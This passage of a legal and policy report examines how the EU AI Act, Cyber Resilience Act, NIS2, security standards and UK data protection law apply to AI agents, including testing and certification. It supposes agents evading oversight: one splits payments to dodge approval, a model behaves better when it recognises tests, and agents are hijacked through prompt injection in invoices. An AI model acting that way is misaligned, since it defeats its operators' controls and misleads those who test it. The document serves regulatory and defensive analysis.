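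A change in one system can also affect another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one vendor's program estimates patients' risk before surgery, and a second vendor's program uses those estimates to decide how closely to monitor patients afterwards. The first vendor updates its program under a plan covered by the program's initial assessment. The second program then becomes less reliable, although it has not changed. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, yet patients face a new risk. Companies that link agents from several vendors could have the same problem whenever one vendor improves its agent.

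Providers can reduce the number of new assessments by making the first one broader. The recruitment vendor could list twenty tools that customers may connect later and describe in advance how it will test each new model. But it would have to assess the risks of all twenty tools before the first sale. If it described more than it tested, it would save money but put its customers at risk.

### When the rules apply

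The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for Annex I products. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. It wanted the new dates to depend on when standards and guidance were available, but Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates, as Schnurr explains.

The amendment is now law. It was published in July as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) in the Official Journal of the European Union. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July 2026 as the day it took effect. The high-risk rules apply from these dates:

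- **2 December 2027** for systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, such as the recruitment agent.
- **2 August 2028** for systems that are high-risk under Annex I, such as an agent in a medical device.

Lawmakers said the delay was mainly because the standards, national authorities and assessment procedures were late. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the new dates give standards bodies more time. But the dates are fixed, so providers will have to comply even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers amend the Act a second time.

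According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the Act applies the high-risk rules to systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date, which the amendment also moved. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A vendor that sells its recruitment agent before December 2027 could therefore avoid the rules as long as it left the design largely unchanged. Few agent vendors can do that for long, because new models appear every few months.

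### Does the Act fit agents?

There is some disagreement about whether the Act covers agents, which only the EU's Court of Justice can finally settle. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned that the definition of an AI system might not capture agents' autonomous actions, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, has since said that the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose AI systems, according to MLex. The Act's wording supports Virkkunen. It defines AI systems as having varying levels of autonomy and producing outputs, including decisions, that can influence virtual environments, which fits agents well.

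The more serious dispute is about whether providers can show that an agent complies. *Ahead of the Curve* (2025), by the research organisation The Future Society, concludes that the technical standards then in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues, who quote this conclusion, think the Act's existing framework already addresses the main risks in principle. But they conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace.

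Bristows draws a less pessimistic conclusion from the same paper. It considers agents the kind of AI to which the Act's existing rules apply most fully, and thinks the difficulty lies in building the records and controls to prove compliance. The two positions are compatible. A provider has a way to comply if it can trace how its agent changes. Otherwise, the Act keeps the agent out of high-risk uses, which is arguably what a safety law should do when nobody can account for a product's behaviour.

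A stronger criticism is that the Act relies so heavily on a purpose chosen before sale. The travel agent and the invoice agent can both spend a company's money and read its email, yet neither has to meet Article 15. Whether the office agent has to meet it depends on how its vendor words the advertisements. Better standards would not change this, because the Act itself sets which purposes are high-risk. The Commission can add uses to Annex III, but only where they threaten health, safety or fundamental rights.

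The Commission could settle some narrower questions without amending the Act. It is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25 and on substantial modification, and its AI Office has included the safety and security of agents in a call for tenders on evaluation. A vendor that wants certainty before those guidelines appear can restrict its agent to the model version and tools it has assessed and clear the agent's memory regularly, though the agent would then adapt less to customers' work.

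## Which EU cyber security laws cover agents that are not high-risk?

Most agents that companies buy do clerical or technical work that is not on the AI Act's high-risk list. Nannini and colleagues sort agents into nine common types, of which only recruitment and clinical agents are high-risk by default. Agents for accounting, customer service, research and IT operations become high-risk only in particular uses, such as running critical infrastructure.

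Two EU cyber security laws can apply to agents that are not high-risk. The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) of 2024 requires manufacturers to make digital products secure and keep them secure after sale. The NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires organisations in critical sectors to manage the risks of the systems they use, whether or not those systems contain AI.

### When an agent is a product

The CRA covers "products with digital elements", which Article 3 defines as software or hardware together with its "remote data processing solutions" (reproduced in Springlex, 2024). The product must also be meant or likely to connect to a device or network, as practically every agent does. In July 2026 the Commission issued non-binding guidance on this definition (European Commission, *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

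If a vendor sells the invoice agent in the EU as a program that customers install on their own computers, that program is a product. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software counts as a product if the user receives it and can run it on their side.

The CRA probably doesn't apply to an agent that the vendor offers only through a web browser. According to the guidance quoted by Lewis Silkin, software that runs remotely is not a product merely because a user can access it. Websites are also outside the CRA, unless they support the functions of a product it covers.

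Many agents fall between these cases. For example, a vendor might supply a phone app for approving payments and run the rest of the agent on its servers. The app is a product. According to SCHUTZWERK's *The new CRA guidance in practice*, the servers count as part of that product if they process data remotely, the product needs them for at least one of its functions, and the manufacturer developed their software or had it developed under its responsibility.

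The vendor's own program for reading invoices meets all three conditions. The model behind it usually fails the last one, because another company developed it for general use. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association, made a similar argument for keeping general-purpose cloud services outside the CRA. On that reading, the model is not part of the product, even though it is the component most open to prompt injection. The vendor's risk assessment still has to cover attacks that reach the product through the model.

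The CRA seems to cover agents that customers install, but probably not agents that they only open in a browser. Mishcon de Reya's *Agentic AI and cybersecurity* (2026), written a month before the final guidance, concluded more broadly that most AI agents fall under the CRA. The vendor of a browser-only agent may instead fall under NIS2 as a cloud provider, but normally only if it is at least medium-sized. A start-up with 20 employees could therefore sell a browser-only invoice agent without security duties under either law. The CRA also doesn't apply to an agent that a company builds only for its own use, since nobody puts it on the market.

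### What the CRA requires of an agent

The manufacturer first assesses the product's security risks. Orrick reports that the manufacturer can't judge them by its own tolerance for risk or by cost. If it can't reduce a risk enough, it may have to change the product's design, functions or purpose. This is stricter than the NCSC's August advice, which lets each organisation choose how much risk to accept. The manufacturer then applies the requirements in Annex I of the CRA.

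The product must have a **secure default configuration**. For example, the invoice agent could be set by default to draft payments but not send them until the customer gives it permission. The product must also have **access controls**, which for an agent should include checking whether the person giving an instruction is entitled to the result. Otherwise, a clerk with no access to the bank account could make a payment through the agent.

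Annex I also requires products to protect data, commands and settings against manipulation the user hasn't authorised. It doesn't mention prompt injection, but an instruction hidden in an invoice is clearly such manipulation.

The manufacturer must limit the attack surface, which is the set of points where an attacker could reach the product. Each inbox, tool and memory store adds another, so the manufacturer should leave unused connections switched off. It must also record security-relevant activity and limit the damage from a successful attack, for example by capping payments.

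**Security updates** are harder to provide for agents than for most software. The CRA requires manufacturers to provide them free of charge and, where feasible, separately from new features. Replacing the model to make an agent resist more attacks will probably also change how the agent handles ordinary invoices. Manufacturers must also handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected period of use if that is shorter, but the model's developer may withdraw the model long before then.

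As under the AI Act, an update can be a substantial modification that requires a new assessment. According to Orrick, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the agent's purpose, significantly alters the security risk or affects compliance. An update that lets a drafting agent send payments would almost certainly meet this test.

For **vulnerability handling**, the manufacturer must list the product's components, fix flaws without delay, give people a way to report them and test the product regularly. Orrick adds that the manufacturer must revise its tests when new threats appear. A manufacturer that reran the same 300 planted instructions every quarter despite new threats would not meet this requirement.

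The CRA bars manufacturers from selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, and it defines a vulnerability broadly enough to include susceptibility to prompt injection. Nobody can yet remove that susceptibility from an LLM, so read literally, the requirement would ban every agent that reads outsiders' text. But the requirement depends on the risk assessment, and "exploitable" means that an adversary could use the weakness effectively under practical conditions. A vendor could argue that a hijacked invoice agent is harmless if the bank pays only known accounts. The more permissions the agent has, the weaker this argument is. No authority can have ruled on the argument yet, because the requirement doesn't apply until December 2027.

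AI also makes any assessment go out of date faster. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) argues that agents which search for flaws can make an unchanged product exploitable after it has passed every check, and that diligent use of the existing procedures can't fix this. This criticism is strongest against the one-off assessment before sale. The duties to keep testing and fixing the product already cover new flaws, though they may work too slowly against attackers who find flaws within hours.

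### Who assesses the product, and from when

CMS's *Does the EU Cyber Resilience Act apply to your product?* explains that a product's class determines how demanding its obligations are. The class depends on the product's core functionality, so the invoice agent isn't classed as a password manager just because it contains a password store.

| Class | Examples | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Most software, including the invoice agent | The manufacturer |
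| Important, class I | Browsers, identity management software, smart home assistants | The manufacturer if it fully applies a harmonised standard or an accepted equivalent; otherwise a notified body |
| Important, class II | Firewalls, software that runs containers | A notified body, or a certifier under a suitable EU scheme |
| Critical | Smartcards, smart meter gateways | A certifier, if the Commission makes certification compulsory; otherwise as for class II |

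An agent that mainly manages employees' accounts and permissions would probably belong in class I, and so would a browser with a built-in agent. Nannini and colleagues note that ETSI excluded browsers with AI agents from its draft browser standard. Without another suitable standard, the maker of such a browser would need a notified body to assess it, while the maker of an ordinary browser could assess its own product.

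If an agent is high-risk, complying with the CRA can also count towards Article 15 of the AI Act, but only the cyber security part. The vendor must show in its CRA declaration that the agent has the level of security Article 15 requires. It must still show that the agent is accurate and robust, although Mishcon de Reya describes an agent that complies with the CRA as compliant with Article 15. If the AI Act lets a vendor assess its own agent but the CRA requires an outside assessor for that class of product, the outside assessor assesses the cyber security.

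The CRA applies in stages. The rules on assessment bodies started in June 2026 (Linklaters, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), and manufacturers' reporting duties started on 11 September 2026 (European Commission, *Safer and more secure digital products*, 2026). The main duties start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment agents and other Annex III systems. Once the main duties apply, a manufacturer that breaks the essential requirements can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Products already on the market by then are covered by the main duties only if someone substantially modifies them later.

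### An energy company under NIS2

NIS2 applies to organisations, usually medium-sized or larger, in sectors such as energy, transport, health and digital infrastructure. It divides them into essential and important entities, which have the same security duties but different supervision. Authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, but they normally act against an important one only when they have evidence of a problem. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state puts it into national law and the details vary.

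Suppose a large electricity network company gives an agent access to its maintenance system. The agent reads sensor data and inspection reports, schedules repairs, orders parts and assigns crews. The company is an essential entity. Digital Watch's *ENISA identifies risk zone sectors in EU cybersecurity assessment* ranks its sector among the most critical and best prepared. If the agent were a safety component in running the network, it would also be high-risk under the AI Act.

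Article 21 requires the company to take appropriate and proportionate measures against risks to its systems, considering the state of the art, their cost and how much harm an incident could do. It lists ten areas that the measures must cover, six of which matter most here.

| Area in Article 21 | What it could mean for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Work out what happens if an attacker makes the agent cancel repairs to a failing transformer |
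| Access control and asset management | Register the agent and give it an account that can schedule work but not operate switches |
| Supply chain security | Check how the vendor tests the agent and how fast it fixes flaws |
| Buying, developing and maintaining systems | Test the agent again when the vendor changes the model |
| Business continuity | Keep a way to schedule urgent repairs without the agent |
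| Checking that measures work | Plant false inspection reports and see what the agent does |

When assessing supplier risk, the energy company must consider the vulnerabilities of each direct supplier and the quality of its products and security practices. The direct supplier here is the agent's vendor. The model's developer is normally the vendor's supplier, so the energy company has to manage that risk through the vendor, for instance with a contract that requires notice before the model changes. An installed agent will eventually come with a CRA declaration that the company can use as evidence, but a browser-only agent may not, so the company would need to ask the vendor for more evidence.

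Article 20 requires the company's directors to approve the measures under Article 21, oversee them and take training. National law must allow authorities to hold directors liable for breaches. A board that approved its measures before the company deployed the agent should check whether they are still appropriate. The maximum fine for essential entities is at least €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

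The small wholesaler is outside NIS2. But an EU food wholesaler with 50 employees would normally be an important entity and would have to consider its invoice agent under the same article.

### What ENISA has published

ENISA's recent work deals mainly with attackers who use AI and much less with attacks on agents. For *ENISA's view on Cybersecurity in the Frontier AI Era*, ENISA (2026) gathered the views of national incident response teams, industry, open-source developers and academics, but did not test any agents.

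The paper finds that AI has shortened the time between discovering a flaw and using it in an attack, potentially to hours or minutes. One company told ENISA that it had catalogued about 80 vulnerabilities in the first quarter of 2025 and close to 500 a year later. Once it used the latest AI tools, it catalogued about 500 a day. This is only one company's account, but it shows why ENISA worries more about fixing flaws than finding them. ENISA also expected open-weight models to match the leading models' abilities within nine to twelve months, a slower pace than AISI measured for cyber tasks that July.

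ENISA thinks human approval may be too slow against such attacks, and that operators of critical services may have to let software install security patches automatically. It warns that this could break systems. The energy company would therefore have to weigh a faster defence against the five countries' advice to require approval for actions that are hard to reverse.

ENISA calls the computers and browsers in which agents work "critical new attack surfaces". It recommends real-time detection on them but gives little further detail. An older ENISA paper, which Nannini and colleagues cite, covers autonomous agents more directly, including false identities and poisoned memory.

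The *ENISA Threat Landscape 2026*, published in September, found that attempts to overload websites or services with traffic made up 51.3% of recorded activity in 2025, and unauthorised access made up 39.5% (ENISA, 2026). The report describes AI as a tool for criminals, states and propagandists, but has no chapter on agents. The lack of one is weak evidence that attackers left agents alone, because a hijacked agent can look like an authorised program in the logs. The data also end before OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. In November, *European cyber security watchdog* (Kitson, 2026) reported that ENISA rated the threat to the EU in 2025 and 2026 as "substantial", with AI as one of the causes.

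### Harm without an attacker

When the invoice agent splits a payment to avoid a manager's approval, it uses only its own permissions, and nobody has broken in, stolen a password or planted an instruction. The CRA requires security against threats that exploit a weakness, and its rule on exploitable vulnerabilities refers to an adversary. A lawyer could argue that the agent's own behaviour is a threat, because EU law defines cyber threats broadly. But the requirements are about protecting the product and its data, so a vendor could meet all of them and still sell an agent that evades its customer's rules or misreads £1,840 as £18,400.

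NIS2 covers more, because Article 21 applies to all hazards, including system failures and human error. Suppose a manager tells the maintenance agent to reduce overtime, and it postpones inspections until a transformer fails and a town loses power. The outage disrupts an essential service, so the regulator can ask whether the company considered this risk when it gave the agent control of the schedule. If the agent only orders thousands of euros' worth of unneeded parts, the company loses money but its systems and service are unharmed, so Article 21 offers little help.

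Another gap is the settings that customers choose. The CRA can require a vendor to supply the invoice agent with narrow permissions, but it doesn't stop the wholesaler from then giving the agent access to every account. Neither law requires a company outside the NIS2 sectors to keep those permissions narrow.

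## Which standards can an agent be checked against, and who may certify it?

A company that neither law protects can still ask its vendor to meet a published standard and let an independent body check that it does. The best match for the invoice agent is EN 304 223, a European standard on the security of AI systems that is based on a British code. Its requirements cover permissions, logs and testing but do not mention agents, and its publisher, ETSI, appears not to have released its method for assessing conformity. A vendor can already get a certificate under another standard, ISO/IEC 42001, but that certificate covers the organisation, not the agent.

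### From a British code to a European standard

In January 2025, the UK government published its voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, which has 13 principles, and offered it to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April, with 72 items that organisations can track, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. After a three-month approval procedure, ETSI published a revised version in December 2025 as EN 304 223. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. The trade association techUK reported in *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* that the UK code would change to match.

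The full text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), divides the 13 principles among five phases: four for design, five for development, one for deployment, two for maintenance and one for the end of a system's life. Each principle has numbered provisions, 72 in all. Only eight of these concern maintenance, although much of what can go wrong with an agent happens after launch.

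The duties fall mainly on developers and system operators. The company that made the model behind the invoice agent is a developer, and so is the vendor that built the agent on it. The wholesaler is a system operator.

In a standard, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, and 23 of the 72 provisions contain only "should". An organisation can claim to conform while ignoring all 23, including those on building in human oversight and using independent security testers.

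ETSI's introduction lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from other software. But the provision on analysing threats gives other examples, such as data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. An assessor who worked only from those examples could miss indirect prompt injection, the main threat to the invoice agent.

### What evidence would satisfy the standard?

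Three of the provisions are especially useful for checking an agent. Provision 5.1.2-6 requires developers and operators to give any AI system that interacts with other systems or data only the permissions it needs, and to assess the risks of those permissions. For the invoice agent, the evidence would start with a list of every permission and the reason for it. The assessor should compare the vendor's list, which may be out of date, with the bank's own record of what the agent's credentials allow. The assessor could then test whether the limit works by trying to pay £1 to an unknown account.

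Provision 5.4.2-1 requires operators to log system and user actions so that they can investigate incidents and fix weaknesses. An assessor could pick a payment from last month's bank statement and ask the wholesaler to trace it back to the email that prompted it, through every tool the agent used. A log entry showing only that the agent approved the payment would not support an investigation, as the case of the hijacked procurement agent showed. The provision does not set a retention period for logs or bar the agent from changing them, so a buyer who wants either requirement would need to put it in the contract.

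Under provision 5.4.1-2, developers should treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Evidence of this would be a record of each change to the model or tools, with a test report dated before the change reached customers. The provision is a recommendation, though, and ETSI doesn't define "major". A separate provision requires developers and operators to rerun evaluations on released models they intend to use. That would arguably cover replacing the model, but not adding a payment tool.

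Anyone can collect such evidence, but people may disagree about how much is enough. ETSI has planned a companion document, TS 104 216, on assessing conformity with EN 304 223. techUK described it as still in development in January 2026, and ETSI appears not to have published it by early December. Until ETSI publishes it, each certifier has to devise its own method, and two certifiers could set very different tests for the same agent.

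Work on agents themselves is at an earlier stage. The programme of ETSI's security conference in October 2026 included a 20-minute talk on EN 304 223 as a baseline for agentic AI (ETSI, 2026). None of the documents featured on *TC SAI*, the page of ETSI's AI security committee, has agents in its title. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, is studying agents more directly in its project *Security evaluation methods for Artificial Intelligence agent*. Four Chinese organisations, including China Telecom and China Mobile, back the project, which is due to finish in December 2027. It will produce a technical report, not a standard that a certifier could use.

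### How a standard gains legal force under the AI Act

Following EN 304 223 does not give a provider a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the EU has not cited the standard in the Official Journal. JTC 21, a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, writes the standards meant to give that presumption. National standards bodies send experts to the committee, and the UK's body is still a member of CEN and CENELEC, so British experts can help write these standards even though the AI Act does not apply in Britain.

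The process starts when the European Commission requests a standard. JTC 21 drafts it and sends it to the national bodies for an "enquiry", in which they comment and vote. A second, formal vote normally follows before publication. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews the substance of the standard and has it cited only if it accurately reflects the law.

By early December 2026 one AI Act standard had completed this process.

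| Standard | Subject | Position |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management: how a provider organises its compliance work | Published in July 2026 and cited in October |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management: how a provider finds, judges and reduces risks to people | Draft, at enquiry since May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cyber security of AI systems | Draft, at enquiry since May 2026 |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes EN 18286 as one part of a broader suite of standards. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. The vendor of the recruitment agent can therefore use EN 18286 to organise its work, but the standard it needs for showing that the agent resists attack is still a draft. Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, also lists drafts on logging and human oversight.

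None of the three titles in the table mentions agents, and neither does the scope of the risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026). But the draft repeats the Act's definition of foreseeable misuse, which includes interaction with other AI systems. A provider that follows the draft would therefore have to consider how its agent responds to a false message from another agent.

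The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but does not specify what level of risk is acceptable. One provider might accept hidden instructions changing the ranking of one CV in a thousand, while another might accept one in fifty. Both could conform to the draft, so a customer comparing their agents would need to see each provider's criteria and test results.

The standards for high-risk systems don't cover the models behind agents. The Commission had not requested any standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. Developers of those models can follow the code of practice instead.

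### Why the standards are late

The Commission first asked for the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The Act's text was not final until more than a year later, so JTC 21 started work on requirements that lawmakers were still changing. In June 2025 the Commission revised the request and moved the deadline to August 2025, which the committee also missed. The cyber security draft was due to go to enquiry in August 2025 but went in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*.

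The subject is also new, and the committee could not simply adopt an existing text. Many existing management standards help organisations control risks to themselves, whereas the AI Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. The draft standard on risk management explicitly excludes risks faced by organisations.

In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC agreed to speed up the development of standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft can skip the formal vote if its enquiry has a positive result. Comments from the enquiry are then deferred to the next version. A smaller group would also finish the most delayed drafts. According to CMS, several committee members warned that these measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

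The objection matters for agents because CEN and CENELEC could publish the cyber security standard unchanged even if a national body pointed out during the enquiry that it didn't cover stolen agent credentials. On the other hand, a standard that arrives after the rules start would do little to help providers prepare for them. EN 18286 took roughly nine months from enquiry to publication and about three more to citation. At that pace, the other two drafts would gain legal effect in spring 2027, some months before the rules for recruitment agents start on 2 December. But a standard on attacks may well take longer to agree than EN 18286, which covers paperwork.

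Who writes these standards is also disputed. The European Ombudsman recorded that a complainant had questioned the transparency of the process and the range of experts in JTC 21. In the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the process more open. Outsiders have good reason to want this, because a standard can settle questions that lawmakers left open, such as how thoroughly a vendor must test against prompt injection.

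### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate proves

Under ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, an organisation assigns responsibilities for the AI it develops or uses, assesses the risks, audits itself and corrects the problems it finds. It also decides which parts of its business its AI management system covers and explains which of the standard's controls it has left out.

If an organisation passes an outside audit, the certifier issues a certificate that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit every year. The certificate proves that an outside body found a working management system within the stated scope.

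The certificate does not prove that any particular agent is secure. The vendor's procedure might be to test each new version with planted instructions and have a manager sign the result. The auditor may then find ten versions and ten signed reports, each showing that the agent obeyed one planted instruction in fifty and that the manager accepted this. The vendor would keep its certificate because it followed its procedure, and the wholesaler would get an agent with that failure rate.

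The certificate is still useful because a vendor with a management system is more likely to know which customers have a faulty version and to have someone responsible for fixing it. The wholesaler should check that the scope includes the invoice agent, then ask for the test reports, since the auditor only sampled them. The certificate doesn't give the vendor a presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because the EU has cited EN 18286, not ISO/IEC 42001.

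A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (2025), adds to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems. It requires audit teams to know about AI and its risks, and certifiers to allow enough audit time for the organisation's size and use of AI. But it covers audits of management systems, so it does not require certifiers to test an agent by attacking it.

### Who checks the certifiers?

In both the UK and the EU, a company can sell certificates without official approval, unless the law reserves the task for particular bodies. Buyers can look for an accredited certifier, which is one that a national accreditation body has assessed as competent and impartial. The UK's national accreditation body is UKAS, and each EU country has its own. Accreditation covers named standards, so a certifier accredited for information security is not automatically accredited for ISO/IEC 42001.

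Under the AI Act, a national authority designates notified bodies after checking their independence, competence and resources, and notifies the Commission. A British certifier could become a notified body only if the EU and the UK had an agreement that allowed it.

The provisions on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the systems these bodies would assess do not have to comply until December 2027 or August 2028. Until then, few providers need an assessment, and certifiers have little reason to hire specialists who can attack an agent. The cyber security standard they would use, which JTC 21 is writing for the AI Act, is still a draft. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to conformity assessment to help until the standards are ready. The guide isn't binding, and some of the technical references it singles out are general ones on the vocabulary of conformity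 assessment, which don't help an assessor decide how many planted instructions to try.

A shortage of notified bodies would delay makers of medical devices and some biometric systems more than it would delay most agent vendors, because the vendor of a recruitment agent, for example, assesses its own product. If that vendor wants an outside opinion, it must buy one privately.

### The UK's plans for an assurance market

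The UK government has tried to develop that market instead of requiring certificates by law. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (September 2025) counted 524 companies that provided AI assurance in the UK in 2024 and estimated that they contributed £1.01 billion to the economy. It forecast that this contribution would exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the country removed barriers to using AI. That would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years, so the figure is better read as an ambition than a prediction.

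Independent assurance firms made up only a small part of this market. The department wanted more of them because many companies lack the skills to check AI themselves. It planned an £11 million innovation fund, and a consortium to draft a code of ethics and a skills framework for assurance professionals. The framework could help the wholesaler judge whether a tester is qualified, but it would not set the test an agent has to pass.

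The government that wrote the roadmap left office in 2026, and its successor broke up the department. The government's website now labels the roadmap as a publication of the 2024 to 2026 Starmer government. As of early December, the new government appears not to have reported which of the roadmap's promises it has kept or dropped, so companies cannot rely on any of them.

Ministers have since begun to talk about "AI verification". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), published on 12 October, describes it as checking whether claims about how AI systems were developed, tested and assessed stand up to scrutiny. For the invoice agent, a verifier might confirm that the vendor ran the 300 reported attacks on the version it sells and did not leave out the failures. This would help buyers, who currently have to trust a vendor's own figures.

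But a verified claim isn't necessarily useful. The verifier could truthfully confirm that all 300 attacks failed even if every attack was crude. The government promised details of its support "in the coming months", but so far vendors have no scheme to join.

### Can a certificate keep up with an agent?

Critics of one-off audits argue that a certificate may describe an agent that no longer exists. If the developer replaces the model every four months, an annual audit will miss two of the three models in use that year. In January, ETSI (2026) similarly called audits at a single point in time "no longer sufficient" for AI systems that change through updates, retraining and new data.

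ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026) sets out an alternative. A company first lists the laws, standards and internal rules its system must satisfy. It then turns each requirement into something a program can measure, with a threshold. Software collects the measurements while the system runs, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's status. If a result falls outside its threshold, the company has to correct the fault, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked. The process can end with a certificate being withdrawn.

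For the invoice agent, one measurement might be the number of payments to accounts missing from the supplier file, with a threshold of zero. Another might compare the agent's permissions with the approved list every hour. If a clerk connected a second bank account, the wholesaler would learn of it that day rather than at the next annual audit.

Continuous testing can also gather evidence that would be impractical to collect in a single audit. Showing that a fraudster has less than a 5% chance of success over 100 forged invoices requires nearly 6,000 tests without a successful attack. A program that tried 300 new attacks every night would reach that number in 20 nights, though repeating the same 300 attacks would add very little evidence. If the developer then replaced the model, the count would have to start again, so a company whose model changed every month would lack good evidence for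 most of the year.

This method has several weaknesses. Software can measure only what someone thought to quantify, so an agent that finds a new way round a rule may keep every measurement within its threshold. A model that recognises the nightly attacks as a test may behave better during them. ETSI allows companies to run the whole process themselves or have an outside body assess or certify them, so a continuous result isn't necessarily independent. ETSI also acknowledges that the AI Act doesn't explicitly require this method, though it expects future harmonised standards to require something similar.

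The cost may be too high for a small vendor. A cheaper option is to repeat the assessment whenever the model, tools or permissions change. This works if the vendor knows about each change in advance. EN 304 223 recommends that developers offer previews of new models and access to fixed versions. A vendor could then keep the old model running while it tests the new one. This approach would still miss gradual changes, such as those in an agent's memory, which need regular monitoring.

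The objection also applies more to some evidence than to the rest. A result about how often the model obeys planted instructions is out of date as soon as the model changes. The bank's refusal to pay unknown accounts doesn't depend on the model, so a check of that limit stays valid until someone changes the bank's settings or the supplier file. An assessor could issue a certificate that names the model version, tools and permissions, and lists the fixed limits separately. When one of these changed, only the parts of the certificate that depended on it would lapse. After a model update, the wholesaler would know that its evidence about the model was out of date but that the check of where its money could go was still valid.

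## What do data protection and consumer law require of organisations that use agents?

The wholesaler may buy an agent that has no certificate, but it must comply with data protection law as soon as the agent reads an email with a person's name in it. In both the UK and the EU, an organisation is responsible for what its agent does with personal data. Under UK consumer law, a business is also responsible for how its agent treats customers, just as it is for how its staff treat them. Neither area of law has special rules for agents, and UK regulators spent much of 2026 explaining how the general rules apply.

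### The ICO's report and draft guidance

The ICO, now called the Information Commission's Office, published a report on agents in January 2026. The ICO expects organisations to face new risks and opportunities, and sets out four scenarios for the next two to five years. In the scenario that the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) calls "just good enough to be everywhere", agents can still do only a limited range of things well, but most organisations use them anyway. That could be the hardest scenario for data protection, because agents would make many mistakes with many people's data.

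Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, points out that the report isn't guidance. The lawyers Gillham and Luo (2026) say the report's main concerns are transparency, human oversight, data minimisation and "purpose creep", in which an organisation gradually uses data for more purposes than it originally stated.

The ICO is also revising its guidance on automated decisions, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the rules. The DRCF expected the update in March 2026. The ICO has produced a draft, but *AdTech 3.0* (2026), its 13 November report on agents in advertising, still listed the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice on the same subjects will follow. Organisations therefore have to apply the new rules before the ICO's guidance on them is final.

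### An agent that reads a customer's mailbox

Suppose a company sells an agent that manages household bills. A customer connects her email account, and the agent finds her bills, looks for cheaper suppliers, cancels old contracts and writes to the companies involved.

The company is the controller, the organisation with the main duties under data protection law, because it decides what the agent is for and which data it uses. A model developer that handles the emails only on the company's instructions is a processor, which has fewer duties. If the developer also uses the emails to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. The customer has no such duties because the law exempts purely personal activities, but this exemption doesn't cover the company. The company also can't blame the agent for failing to comply. Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation,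 said in October that autonomy was "not an excuse for poor compliance" (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*).

Purpose limitation means the company must collect data for stated purposes and not use it for incompatible ones. An instruction such as "sort out my finances" is too vague to set a useful limit. If the agent finds a hospital letter while looking for the gas bill, it could use the letter to suggest travel insurance. The company should define the purpose more narrowly, such as finding and paying regular household bills, and check every tool it adds against that definition.

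Data minimisation limits the company to the personal data it needs for that purpose. The DRCF warns that organisations may be tempted to give agents unrestricted access to improve their performance, and recommends tiers of access like those for employees. If the customer has 40,000 emails and only 300 are bills, an agent with access to the whole mailbox can read more than a hundred times as many messages as it needs. The company could instead give the agent a search tool that returns only messages from known suppliers.

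Where an agent handles personal data, minimisation therefore turns much of the NCSC's voluntary advice on least privilege into a legal duty.

The mailbox also contains other people's data. A friend may have written to the customer about an illness, and the customer can't consent on the friend's behalf. The law allows organisations to use health data only if they meet one of a short list of conditions, few of which would fit a bill-paying service. The company's safest course is to build an agent that never opens such messages.

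The company must also take security measures appropriate to the risk. The law doesn't require it to stop every prompt injection. But if a hidden instruction made the agent forward the mailbox to a stranger, the ICO could ask why the agent was able to send messages to unknown addresses. According to the DRCF, the ICO's cyber security requirements draw on NCSC guidance, so the ICO could also ask whether the company had followed the NCSC's advice on agents.

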